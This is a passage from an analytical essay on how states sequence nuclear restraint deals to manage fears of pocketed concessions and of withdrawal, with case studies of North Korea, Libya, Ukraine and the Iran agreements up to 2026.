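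B can also admit a third-party inspector that reports only whether B is complying. This helps if B believes A cannot get the rest of what the inspector learns, which became harder to believe after the CIA's use of the UN inspections in Iraq. New technology might reduce the need for inspectors. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes judging a technology by how much it improves A's view from outside, how well the two sides can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and how it affects concealment. The INF sensor did well on control. A better satellite can help A verify a deal without entering B's territory, but B cannot stop it from photographing air defenses as well.

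### Combining the terms

Most of these instruments ease one fear by worsening the other, so a deal will usually need several of them. In the running example, B could dismantle first in small steps, stop at a rebuild cost of 2.5, and leave the remaining machines under seal. If A insisted on the last step, it could put the final payment in escrow before B acted. These terms would protect B's compensation for dismantling, but B would still depend on A's assurance or a guarantor to ease its fear of attack.

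| Instrument | A's fear that B will pocket the concessions | B's fear that A will withdraw or attack | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loading | Worsens | Eases fear of withdrawal | B gains more by building than by continuing |
| Back-loading | Eases | Worsens | B's option lapses before A has paid |
| Small steps | Eases | Eases, except at the last step | B's program comes in one large piece |
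| Capability under seal | Worsens, compared with dismantlement | Eases fear of withdrawal | B has a secret plant or can finish before A responds |
| Payment in escrow | Eases | Eases, for the sum deposited | A can freeze the fund, or the concession cannot be stored |
| Returnable uranium in custody | Eases | Eases if B trusts the custodian | The custodian will not return the uranium |
| Snapback of sanctions | Eases | Worsens | A is too slow to use it, or uses it without cause |
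| B's right to restart | Worsens | Eases fear of withdrawal | B's rebuild cost is too high, or A attacks |
| B's assets in A's hands | Eases | Worsens | A gains more by seizing them than by keeping the deal |
| A's assets in B's territory | Worsens if B can use what it seizes | Eases | Companies will not invest |
| Guarantor | Worsens if the protection is unconditional | Eases | The guarantor loses interest or cannot restrain A |
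| Inspection | Eases | Worsens if A learns where to strike | B's nuclear sites hold other military secrets |

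## What happened when North Korea, Libya and Ukraine made such trades?

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which divided their trade into matched steps. North Korea had one working plutonium reactor, at Yongbyon, which could produce up to one bomb's worth of material a year. It was also building two larger reactors, and Lawrence estimates that finishing them would have raised its potential output to around thirty bombs' worth a year. It already held some 8,000 spent fuel rods from the small reactor. Gary Samore, an American official, told senators that North Korea had 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium from that fuel, enough for several bombs.

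### The schedule of the Agreed Framework

North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant at once and to dismantle them later. In return, it would get two light water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003, according to NTI, a nonproliferation organization. Until the first reactor was ready, the United States would arrange shipments of heavy fuel oil to replace the energy lost through the freeze. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1994), shipments would start within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year. In 1995, the United States and its allies set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors and supply the oil.

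KEDO and North Korea then attached a schedule to their reactor contract.

| What the United States and KEDO do | What North Korea does | Which fear the step eases |
|---|---|---|
| Send a presidential letter and begin oil shipments | Freezes its plants and puts the spent fuel rods under surveillance | Both, since either side can stop if the other does |
| Sign the reactor contract | Admits routine inspections | America's fear that the North will take the oil and keep working |
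| Build much of the first reactor, without its key nuclear parts | Then opens a suspected waste site and accounts for its past work | The North's fear that America will lose interest once it has its answers |
| Deliver the key nuclear parts | Ships the fuel rods abroad | Both, since the deliveries and shipments overlap |
| Finish the first reactor | Begins dismantling its own | The North's fear of disarming for a promise |
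| Finish the second reactor | Finishes dismantling | The North's fear, until the last plant is gone |

The inspections were the hardest step to schedule. The International Atomic Energy Agency wanted to visit two sites to find out how much plutonium North Korea had already made. North Korean negotiators did not want to reveal this early, and talked of keeping "leverage until the bitter end". But American law prohibited the export of nuclear components to a country in poor standing with the agency, so the American team asked experts what percentage of a reactor KEDO could build without them. North Korea would see that much of the reactor built before it opened the sites, and KEDO would still hold the components needed to make it work.

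The written promise behind the schedule was much weaker than the schedule. The framework was not a treaty, and the American delegation's lawyer denied that it was even an agreement. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised North Korea's new leader, Kim Jong Il, that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange financing for the oil and reactors. If the consortium failed to deliver them, he would try to supply them from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress. Republicans won control of both houses less than three weeks later.

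### Why the two governments chose reactors

Lawrence argues that the negotiators chose reactors over fossil-fuel plants because reactors would create lasting ties. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a quarrel over who would build them. North Korea wanted American reactors and American financing. The Clinton administration knew Congress would not pay for them, so it persuaded South Korea and Japan to cover most of the cost. North Korea then fought for months to keep an "American face" on the project. A government that only wanted electricity should have cared much less about the builder's nationality. Lawrence infers that North Korea feared the United States would find it easy to abandon a project that other countries had paid for.

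National pride could also explain the quarrel, since North Korea would have had to accept reactors from the rival government in Seoul. Lawrence responds by citing a March 1995 North Korean statement that called the choice of a South Korean model a declaration that the United States would break the deal. The statement is useful evidence, but a negotiator who was merely embarrassed might have said the same in public.

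Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence in an interview that the reactor project would have meant the United States "was hardwired in". But Mitchell Reiss called the reactors a "shiny new toy" for the regime, and Samore said "God knows" why the North insisted on them. Reiss did expect that training operators, arranging insurance and upgrading the electricity grid would keep Americans in the country for a very long time. The interviews therefore support the claim that the reactors would have created ties more strongly than the claim that both governments chose them for that purpose. The officials also gave these accounts more than twenty years later, when they knew how the deal had ended.

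The schedule is also consistent with a less friendly reading, that North Korea may have been playing for time. It did not have to start dismantling anything until KEDO had finished the first reactor, so a regime that wanted to stall would have liked a slow project too. Such a regime could have agreed to depend on American fuel later, however heavily, if it never expected to reach that stage.

Lawrence's best reply is that North Korea had lost more than 98 percent of its emerging capacity to make plutonium by the end of the freeze, during which its two larger reactors fell into ruin. A fixed plan to cheat from the outset is hard to believe, because North Korea had done only modest centrifuge studies before 1994 and would have been trading a nearly ready bomb program for one that barely existed. These losses do not show that North Korea wanted normal relations, however, because the alternative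 in 1994 may have been an American attack on Yongbyon, which would have destroyed the reactors anyway.

### Late deliveries and secret centrifuges

Congress held hearings on the deal in January 1995. Senator John McCain objected that North Korea would receive a working reactor before it dismantled anything, and so could pocket the concession. Congress barred American funding for the reactors, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher promised to limit American contributions to KEDO to $30 million a year. These limits reduced what the United States could lose if North Korea cheated. On Lawrence's account, they also removed much of North Korea's reason to believe that the United States would stay in the deal.

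KEDO was in a funding crisis by July 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *KEDO, North Korea Sign Protocols As Funding Crisis Continues* (1996). It finished its 1997 oil deliveries two months late, which the Arms Control Association's *'Canning,' Fuel Deliveries On Track in North Korea* attributes partly to KEDO's lack of money and partly to North Korea's poor facilities for unloading and storing the oil. In October 1998, Congress was reluctant to approve $35 million for more oil, as the Carnegie Endowment (1998) complained. The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO poured the first concrete for them in August 2002, when both should have been nearly finished under the original plan.

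North Korea had meanwhile returned to uranium enrichment. Lawrence dates this to 1997, when it began to procure centrifuge equipment after the program had been apparently dormant for several years. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and reported that it had admitted to a secret enrichment program, although it later denied this. The next month, the Bush administration got KEDO to suspend oil shipments starting in December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

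North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the small reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It began reprocessing the 8,000 rods. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that by 2004, American officials thought North Korea might have made four to six bombs from them. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. By then, America's allies had spent nearly $2 billion on a reactor that KEDO never finished.

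The deal ended while North Korea could still build nuclear weapons. North Korea had most reason to fear a US withdrawal after it had lost that option, but in 2002 it still had the rods and a reactor it could restart, and it used both within months. In the model, a stronger state that cuts off a weaker one while the weaker one can still build ends up facing an armed rival, as the United States did.

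The Bush administration had several reasons to act as it did anyway. It believed that North Korea was already cheating, in which case the United States was getting only a partial freeze for its oil. American intelligence agencies had concluded that the North had probably built at least one weapon already, so the administration may have thought there was less left to prevent. Lawrence adds that the United States had invested so little in the reactors that it lost little by abandoning them. None of these reasons depended on North Korea having disarmed too far. The frozen plants gave North Korea some insurance because it could restart them, but the threat of a restart did not keep the oil coming.

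### Does the order of events show who defected first?

Nicholas Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that North Korea began its secret enrichment only after the United States had repeatedly delayed promised benefits, including sanctions relief. The dates fit this argument, since KEDO was short of money in 1996 and the known centrifuge purchases began the next year. Pauly acknowledges in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025) that some analysts blame the slow pace of reactor construction, but notes that North Korea "cheated anyway".

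It is uncertain when North Korea decided to start a secret program. Outsiders can date some of its purchases, but a government may make that decision years before anyone notices it buying parts. The timing of the purchases may also have depended on the seller. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in centrifuges, was a likely source of the technology, and North Korea could have bought it when he was ready to sell, regardless of what KEDO was doing.

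There is also disagreement about what counts as defection. An oil shipment that arrives two months late is poor performance, but few people would call it a betrayal. The framework set 2003 as a target date for the reactors, and both sides could argue about who had caused the delays. Miller describes the enrichment program as a violation of the deal's spirit. That is perhaps too lenient, because the framework committed North Korea to take steps toward implementing its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which it had promised not to enrich uranium.

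In North Korea's view, the larger American breach may have concerned the two governments' agreement to move toward full normalization of political and economic relations. Iran Watch's *The Next North Korea?* (2024), which summarizes a discussion among Gallucci and other former officials, suggests that the North Koreans probably considered this central to the bargain, while the Americans may not have treated it as a working commitment. Each side could then believe that it was mostly complying and the other was not.

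Even a perfect chronology would leave North Korea's motive uncertain, because a state that fears withdrawal and a state that plans to cheat may do the same thing. In the running example, suppose B has dismantled its known plants until rebuilding them would cost 2.7, but it can secretly keep a small plant that holds the cost at 1. If A cuts its payment to 0.2, the secret plant is worth 1.7 to B, because B can build a weapon after all. If B sees a 30 percent chance that A will soon do this, B should be willing to pay about 0.5 for the plant, leaving aside the risk of being caught, even if it means to comply for as long as A keeps paying. But if A finds the plant, it cannot see that intention. It concludes that B is preparing to take the concessions and build a weapon anyway, which gives A a reason to stop paying.

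Lawrence considers the enrichment program a hedge of this kind. He reports that the main changes in North Korea's nuclear behavior over the eight years followed KEDO's political and financial fortunes. This is the right kind of evidence, because a regime that had always planned to cheat would have had less reason to respond to KEDO's budget, but eight years in one country give only a few such changes to compare. The record supports the claim that the United States was falling behind on deliveries before the known cheating began, but it does not establish that faster deliveries would have prevented the cheating.

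### Libya's disarmament and the war of 2011

Libya accepted a much riskier order of steps than North Korea. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told the British that Libya wanted to resolve concerns about its unconventional weapons. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, describes the secret talks that followed. Kusa wanted a sign of good faith first, but the CIA's negotiator, Stephen Kappes, answered that the United States would offer nothing until it could verify that Libya had eliminated the programs.

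Libya was still hiding things that autumn. In October, Germany and Italy helped the United States and Britain stop the *BBC China*, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Faced with this evidence, Libya let American and British experts in. During their visit, Qaddafi asked Kappes whether he could trust George W. Bush, and Kappes said yes, if Qaddafi disarmed. The Middle East Forum's *Libya and the U.S.* similarly reports that Qaddafi's government sought guarantees that the American gestures were not a trick to destroy it.

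On December 19, 2003, Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. It had admitted buying uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and getting weapon design documents from Khan. Foreign officials visited ten previously secret sites and removed 55,000 pounds of documents and components, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya also received what Miller calls informal security assurances.

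Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the Iraq War for Libya's decision. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, his chapter on Libya, Pauly accepts that the war made American threats more believable but denies that this was enough. Tobey reports that one American negotiator sensed that Saddam Hussein's capture, six days before the announcement, weighed heavily on the Libyans. Pauly thinks the capture nearly ruined the deal, because seeing Saddam made Qaddafi balk until another phone call reassured him. Both accounts are consistent with Qaddafi being afraid of both refusing and complying.

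In February 2011, an uprising began against Qaddafi. The UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and in March the United States, France, Britain and others began bombing his forces. Obama said on March 28 that widening the mission to include regime change would be a mistake. *In Syria, Unlearned Lessons from Libya*, an In These Times opinion piece, accuses him of lying about this, on the grounds that NATO made no effort to negotiate a ceasefire. Rebels captured and killed Qaddafi in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry had claimed that the United States used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya and then attacked it.

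Libya is a doubtful example of withdrawal in the strict sense. The United States had delivered the sanctions relief. It had signed no treaty promising never to attack, and nobody had offered to protect Qaddafi from his own population. The war began more than seven years after the deal, under a different American president, because of Qaddafi's treatment of the uprising.

This defense of the United States would not reassure another government in Qaddafi's position. Such a government wants to survive, and an attack over a new dispute threatens it as much as one that breaks a promise. An assurance that covers only the nuclear dispute leaves out most of A's possible reasons to fight. North Korea was wrong to call the deal a trap, since there is little sign that anyone was planning the 2011 war in 2003. But it was reasonable for North Korea to conclude that disarming had not given Libya lasting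 protection.

It is less clear whether Libya had given up any protection. Libya received a modular plant for converting uranium in 1986, but the plant came without assembly instructions and stayed in storage until 1998. Many of the centrifuges Libya bought on the black market were a first-generation design that Pakistan could not get to work. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that the project "is better described as a plan than a program". Pauly replies that Libya had also bought better equipment, including some second-generation centrifuges and warhead designs, and that its leaders believed they were only a few years from a weapon.

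The leaders' confidence helps explain why disarming felt like a sacrifice, but it would not have deterred NATO. An unfinished program might even have given NATO another reason to attack. To have a weapon by 2011, Libya would have needed to train many more engineers and keep its suppliers while the CIA was watching Khan's network and its shipments. Libya therefore probably gave up only a small chance of having a deterrent, which may also be why it could accept such one-sided terms. In the running example too, B can get very little for its restraint when its rebuild cost is high.

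Libya's fate cannot explain why North Korea built the bomb either, since North Korea had already tested weapons in 2006 and 2009. At most, the war in Libya gave the regime another reason to keep them. Iran saw that war and still signed a nuclear deal in 2015, which Pauly takes as evidence that careful diplomacy can overcome a bad precedent.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine started from a very different position, with finished weapons on its territory. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, along with shorter-range weapons that the military moved to Russia by May 1992. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not order a launch. Ukraine did claim ownership of the warheads and take charge of the troops around them, so it could perhaps have blocked one.

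Ukraine might have gained control of the warheads on its territory with time. It had skilled nuclear scientists, and its factories had built some of the missiles. But it had no plants for enriching uranium, separating plutonium or making warheads, and it relied on Russia for the regular maintenance the warheads needed. Its economy was also collapsing, and both Russia and the United States wanted the weapons gone. Building its own weapons was therefore possible but expensive, and trying to seize full control of the existing ones might have provoked the conflict they were meant to deter.

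Ukraine received material compensation under an agreement it signed with Russia and the United States in January 1994. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia was to supply reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million toward disarmament, and Russia wrote off some of Ukraine's energy debts. This part of the trade went well. Both sides could count the warheads and the fuel, and neither had to deliver everything first. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

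Ukraine received political promises in the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, the United States and Britain on December 5, 1994, the day it joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. The other three governments promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons in an attack on Ukraine, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

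The United States, Britain and Russia did not promise to defend Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because they used "guarantees" for commitments to military allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts, however, use a word that also means "guarantees". The memorandum contained no penalty for a breach, and Russia could veto any action in the Security Council.

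In 2014, Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Vladimir Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had made no such promises. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia did not attend. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, but did not fight. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

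This clearly broke a promise Russia had made in return for nuclear restraint. But Russia was only one of several states that benefited from Ukraine's restraint, and the only one that broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. The United States and Britain had promised much less, and their response in 2014, however weak, did not violate what they had signed. Ukraine's case therefore does not prove that Washington cheats states that disarm.

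Ukraine gave up its leverage over all three governments at once, but their interests differed, a difficulty that a model with one A leaves out. The United States mainly wanted fewer nuclear-armed states and had no claim on Ukrainian land. Russia wanted the warheads too, but some Russian politicians were disputing Ukraine's hold on Crimea before the deal. When Russia broke its word, the others had to decide whether to risk war with a nuclear power for a country they had not promised to defend. A weaker state in this position needs the other recipients to promise help against whichever one is most likely to attack, which is the promise they are least willing to make.

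No one can know whether Ukraine could have prevented the invasions by keeping the warheads. A working arsenal in 2014 might well have deterred Russia. But Ukraine would first have had to get through the 1990s with little money, weapons it did not control, and two much stronger states pressing it to give up the warheads. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet warheads for similar written promises, and Russia has not invaded either. Their closer relations with Moscow may have protected them better than the promises did.

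### How far three famous cases reach

North Korea, Libya and Ukraine come up so often because their deals ended badly, so an estimate of the risk of restraint deals based on these three would count mostly failures. Pauly lists 21 cases, including South Africa, which gave up its weapons and was not invaded afterward. The frequency of betrayal depends on which of these cases count as deals and how long a promise has to last to count as kept.

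The cases are also poor tests of the pure theory. North Korea never reached the stage at which it would have lost the option to build weapons. Libya's attackers had a new reason to fight, and in Ukraine, Russia both took away the warheads and broke its promise. No stronger state in these cases simply waited until its partner was helpless and then stopped paying to save money. The mechanism in the running example is therefore possible, but its most popular illustrations don't confirm it.

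Ukraine's exchange of warheads for Russian fuel worked, which suggests that rivals who distrust each other can still trade countable goods in steps. Promises about borders and survival were much less reliable because nobody could fulfill them in advance. The stronger states got what they wanted in two of the three cases, since neither Libya nor Ukraine has nuclear weapons today. A government deciding whether to offer such a deal may therefore consider the record mostly successful, but one deciding whether to accept will also weigh Qaddafi's death and the invasion of Ukraine.

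## Did the Iran agreements fail because of these two fears?

On May 8, 2018, Donald Trump took the United States out of a nuclear agreement with Iran. International inspectors said Iran was complying, and it could still rebuild what it had given up. In the baseline model, A has no reason to leave a deal while B can still build, because B would respond by building. The United States had also abandoned its deal with North Korea while that country could still build, but the United States had just discovered a secret enrichment program there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported only two small overruns by Iran of a limit on heavy water, both in 2016.

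### How the 2015 agreement divided the risk

Iran reached the agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The same governments had first tried a smaller exchange in an interim deal of November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and diluted or converted its stock enriched to 20 percent, while the others released $4.2 billion of its frozen money in installments, and each side could stop if the other did.

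In the full agreement, Iran had to act before most of the relief arrived. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, filling it with concrete. It could keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The main sanctions relief began in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed the work.

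| Term | Fear it eased | Fear it left or worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that gave a breakout time of about a year | America's fear of pocketing, since it would have time to respond | America's fear of a secret site |
| Surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring | Iran's fear of withdrawal, since it could reinstall them | America's fear of a restart |
| Expiry of the main limits after 10 to 15 years | Iran's fear of giving up its program for good | America's fear of what Iran would do afterwards |
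| American sanctions relief by waiver | America's fear of pocketing, since it could stop the relief | Iran's fear of the next president |
| Snapback of UN sanctions | America's fear that Russia or China would protect Iran after a breach | Iran's fear that another party would use the clause without good cause |

The agreement lifted the nuclear sanctions and left in place most American sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights. This is the kind of separation Pauly recommends, because Iran could get relief without first settling every other dispute. But the remaining sanctions made the relief less valuable, since many foreign banks stayed away for fear of violating them.

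Presidents had to renew the main waivers every 120 or 180 days, so a president could end the deal just by not renewing them. The administration was not due to ask Congress to repeal the underlying laws until 2023. Barack Obama had little choice about this arrangement, since no Republican senator supported the agreement and he could not have gotten a treaty through the Senate.

Under the snapback clause, if a party complained that Iran was in serious breach, the UN Security Council had 30 days to vote to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote and bring back the old sanctions, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. Iran had no equivalent mechanism. The text recorded only that Iran would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. Iran could reinstall centrifuges, but it had no way to make foreign companies reopen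 their offices in Tehran.

### Why the United States left

Trump said he could get a better deal. The running example allows for such a gamble if A is unsure how B will respond. Keeping the deal is worth 6.11 to A. If A cuts the concession to 0.2, it gets 8 if B stays unarmed and 5.30 if B builds, so A does better by cutting if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that B will stay unarmed. The baseline model excludes this gamble by assuming that A knows B's costs.

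The administration had some reason to think Iran was vulnerable, since Iran's oil exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand under the restored sanctions. But the administration's demands did not look like an attempt to improve a nuclear bargain. Two weeks after the withdrawal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment, a withdrawal from Syria, and an end to support for armed groups across the region. Iran would have had to abandon most of its foreign policy to get sanctions relief, so it is doubtful that the administration expected it to accept.

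A credible threat to attack would also explain the withdrawal. If Trump believed that the United States or Israel would stop any attempt to build a nuclear weapon, then in his view Iran had in effect already lost the option to build one, and the model would predict that A, here the United States, stops making concessions. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make this explanation more plausible than it seemed at the time. However, Trump called off a strike on Iran in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, and the United States did not bomb Iran's nuclear plants until six years later. Iran also behaved as though it could safely expand its program, at least in small steps.

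Some critics of the deal objected mainly to its expiry dates, and Obama had acknowledged that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years. The expiry dates are a good reason to seek an extension, but a weaker reason to leave in the third year. Suppose A pays 0.389 for five periods and B then builds regardless of what A does. A still gets 5.63, compared with 5.30 if B builds now. A does better by leaving early only if those five periods would reduce its later payoff from 5.30 to less than about 4.7, perhaps because B would use the money to strengthen its defenses.

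Domestic politics explains the timing best. Trump had campaigned against the agreement, and he annoyed his own supporters each time he had to renew the sanctions waivers, which was several times a year. His defense secretary, James Mattis, had told senators in 2017 that staying in was in the national interest. Leaving would harm the country over many years, while Trump would benefit politically at once. The model cannot represent this difference because it treats A as a single actor. Hopes of Iranian weakness may still have made the decision easier, and the public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

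### The evidence of concealment

Defenders of the withdrawal argue that Iran had never been honest. It had built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret. In January 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive from a Tehran warehouse, and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented parts of it eight days before Trump left the deal. The files described an organized effort to design and build nuclear warheads. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at several places Iran had not declared.

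On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate over these sites since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to the report text in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency is now also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

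Most of the weapons work in the archive dated from before 2004, and the IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. The archive shows that Iran lied about its past weapons work and kept its designs, which made the program easier to rebuild. It does not show that Iran was building a weapon while it received sanctions relief. Critics are still right that the estimate of a year's breakout time covered only the plants inspectors knew about, and Iran, which had hidden two plants before, might hide a third. The archive, like a secret plant in North Korea, could have served a government that planned to cheat or one that expected its partner to cheat.

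### How Iran responded

In the model, B builds as soon as A cuts the concession, but Iran did much less. It stayed within the limits for a year while European governments tried to keep trade going. They had little success because their companies feared losing access to the American market. In May 2019, Iran announced it would stop observing some limits, and it took a further step about every 60 days. It passed the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and dropped the last limits on its centrifuges in January 2020.

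The steps grew larger after attacks that Iran blamed on Israel. In November 2020, assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and parliament responded with a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60 percent. By early 2023, an American official estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

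Iran apparently wanted to make the United States worse off for withdrawing, without provoking a war or making a return to the deal impossible. The simplified game doesn't include this middle course, since B either builds or doesn't. Volpe's Goldilocks principle fits this period better. As its program advanced, Iran could make stronger threats, but its promise of restraint became harder to believe. Iranian engineers had learned to run faster centrifuges, and no agreement could remove that knowledge. If Iran had returned to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year.

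### The guarantee that no president could give

Joe Biden became president in January 2021 wanting to restore the agreement, and indirect talks began in Vienna that April. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later American government would leave again. American negotiators answered that Biden could not legally bind his successors. He did not have the Senate votes for a treaty, and a later president could have withdrawn from a treaty too.

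Iran then looked for protection in the physical terms of the deal. Its negotiators wanted to store its advanced centrifuges under seal at home so that it could restart them quickly if Washington withdrew. They also wanted foreign companies to have time to finish their contracts after a withdrawal. Iran asked for a larger option to build because it did not trust the American promise, but this made its own promise less reassuring to Washington.

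In the running example, the risk of a hostile new government in A barely raises the payment B needs if B can safely restart its program, but raises it a great deal if B cannot. Iran was between these two cases. It had shown that it could rebuild, but each step took time, and Israel had attacked its plants and scientists along the way. This may be why the guarantee mattered so much to Iran even though it could still restart its program.

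The talks came close to an agreed text in August 2022 and then stalled. The guarantee was only one of the obstacles. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close its investigation of the undeclared sites, and the Western governments refused to offer that in exchange for a deal. That autumn, Iran crushed large protests at home and supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine, which made a deal politically much harder for Biden. Still, this is the episode in the Iranian record where fear of withdrawal most clearly impeded agreement on terms that both governments otherwise seemed willing to accept.

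### Attacks during negotiations

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and American and Iranian negotiators began talks in April. The two sides had agreed to meet in Oman on June 15. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants, scientists and commanders two days before the meeting, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA in July.

Both fears concern what happens after a deal, but Iran was bombed while it was still negotiating one, so even taking part in talks had not protected it. Israel and the United States could reply that Iran kept adding to its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium during the talks, and that it had no civilian need for so much. They may have feared that Iran was negotiating to gain time, which is a form of pocketing that doesn't require a signed agreement.

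Britain, France and Germany started the UN snapback procedure on August 28. They offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran signed an inspection arrangement with the IAEA in Cairo on September 9, but the three countries did not consider this enough, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of the month. According to Tabnak, Iran cancelled the Cairo arrangement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a new resolution demanding information.

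The Europeans had a legal case for using the snapback clause, since Iran had broken nearly every nuclear limit in the agreement. In Iran's view, the Europeans had punished it for responding to an American breach that no party could punish. The right to use the snapback would have expired on October 18, so the Europeans risked losing their main source of leverage if they waited to see whether Iran would honor the Cairo arrangement.

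On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. Negotiations were under way then too. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*, note that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has suggested that Iran offered in those talks to dilute its most highly enriched uranium. Only the Iranian side has described the offer this way, but dilution later became the minimum in the agreement meant to end the war.

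### The memorandum of June 2026

A ceasefire took hold in early April, and Trump imposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports a few days later. On June 17, he and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out its terms. Both countries and their allies would stop fighting on all fronts, and the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed to most shipping, would reopen. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments gave themselves 60 days, extendable by mutual consent, to negotiate a final nuclear deal.

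| Subject | At once | In a final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | A US license for Iranian sales until August 21 | Lasting access to the market |
| Sanctions | Waivers | Termination of all American and UN sanctions |
| Enriched uranium | Nothing | Dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision, at a minimum |
| Enrichment | Nothing | Left to the negotiators |

The oil license was a small, early concession that Washington could take back. It would have expired less than a week after the 60 days ended, so Iran stood to lose the income almost as soon as the talks failed. Critics in both American parties still objected that Iran could pocket the concession, since it could sell oil before doing anything about its uranium. Iran also secured a promise to "terminate" sanctions, which addressed its concern about waivers based on past experience, but the promise applied only as part of a deal that did not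 yet exist.

Diluting Iran's uranium inside the country was a compromise between the two fears. Iran would lose uranium that it could quickly enrich to weapons grade, but it would keep the diluted material and could enrich it again if it had working centrifuges. According to Davenport, Trump still seemed to want the diluted uranium shipped abroad. He had also dropped his demand for a permanent end to enrichment and would accept a suspension, which he put at 20 years in May and 15 in June. Iran wanted a shorter suspension.

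The nuclear terms were never tested. About two weeks after the signing, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha, but on July 13 Washington reinstated the blockade it had suspended on June 18, according to Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*. RFE/RL's *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran As Trump Says Blockade Back On* reported new American air strikes within hours of Trump's announcement. With the blockade back, even an Iranian exporter with a valid American license would have had to get its oil past the American navy.

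The two sides had not yet exchanged any nuclear concessions, so neither had taken one and then cheated. The memorandum broke down over shipping, where each government could hurt the other immediately and the two disagreed about who controlled the strait. Iran had found leverage that did not depend on uranium. It can close or reopen the strait in a day without losing the ability to do so again. That makes the strait useful for enforcing a deal, but it also lets a dispute over one ship end talks about other issues.

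### The deadlock over uranium and guarantees

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's standard if enriched further. Inspectors have not seen it since. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the agency's report of November 13, 2026, in which the agency could not conclude that there had been "no diversion of declared nuclear material". The agency was reporting a lack of evidence, and its head, Rafael Grossi, has also said that he sees no rebuilding at the bombed sites.

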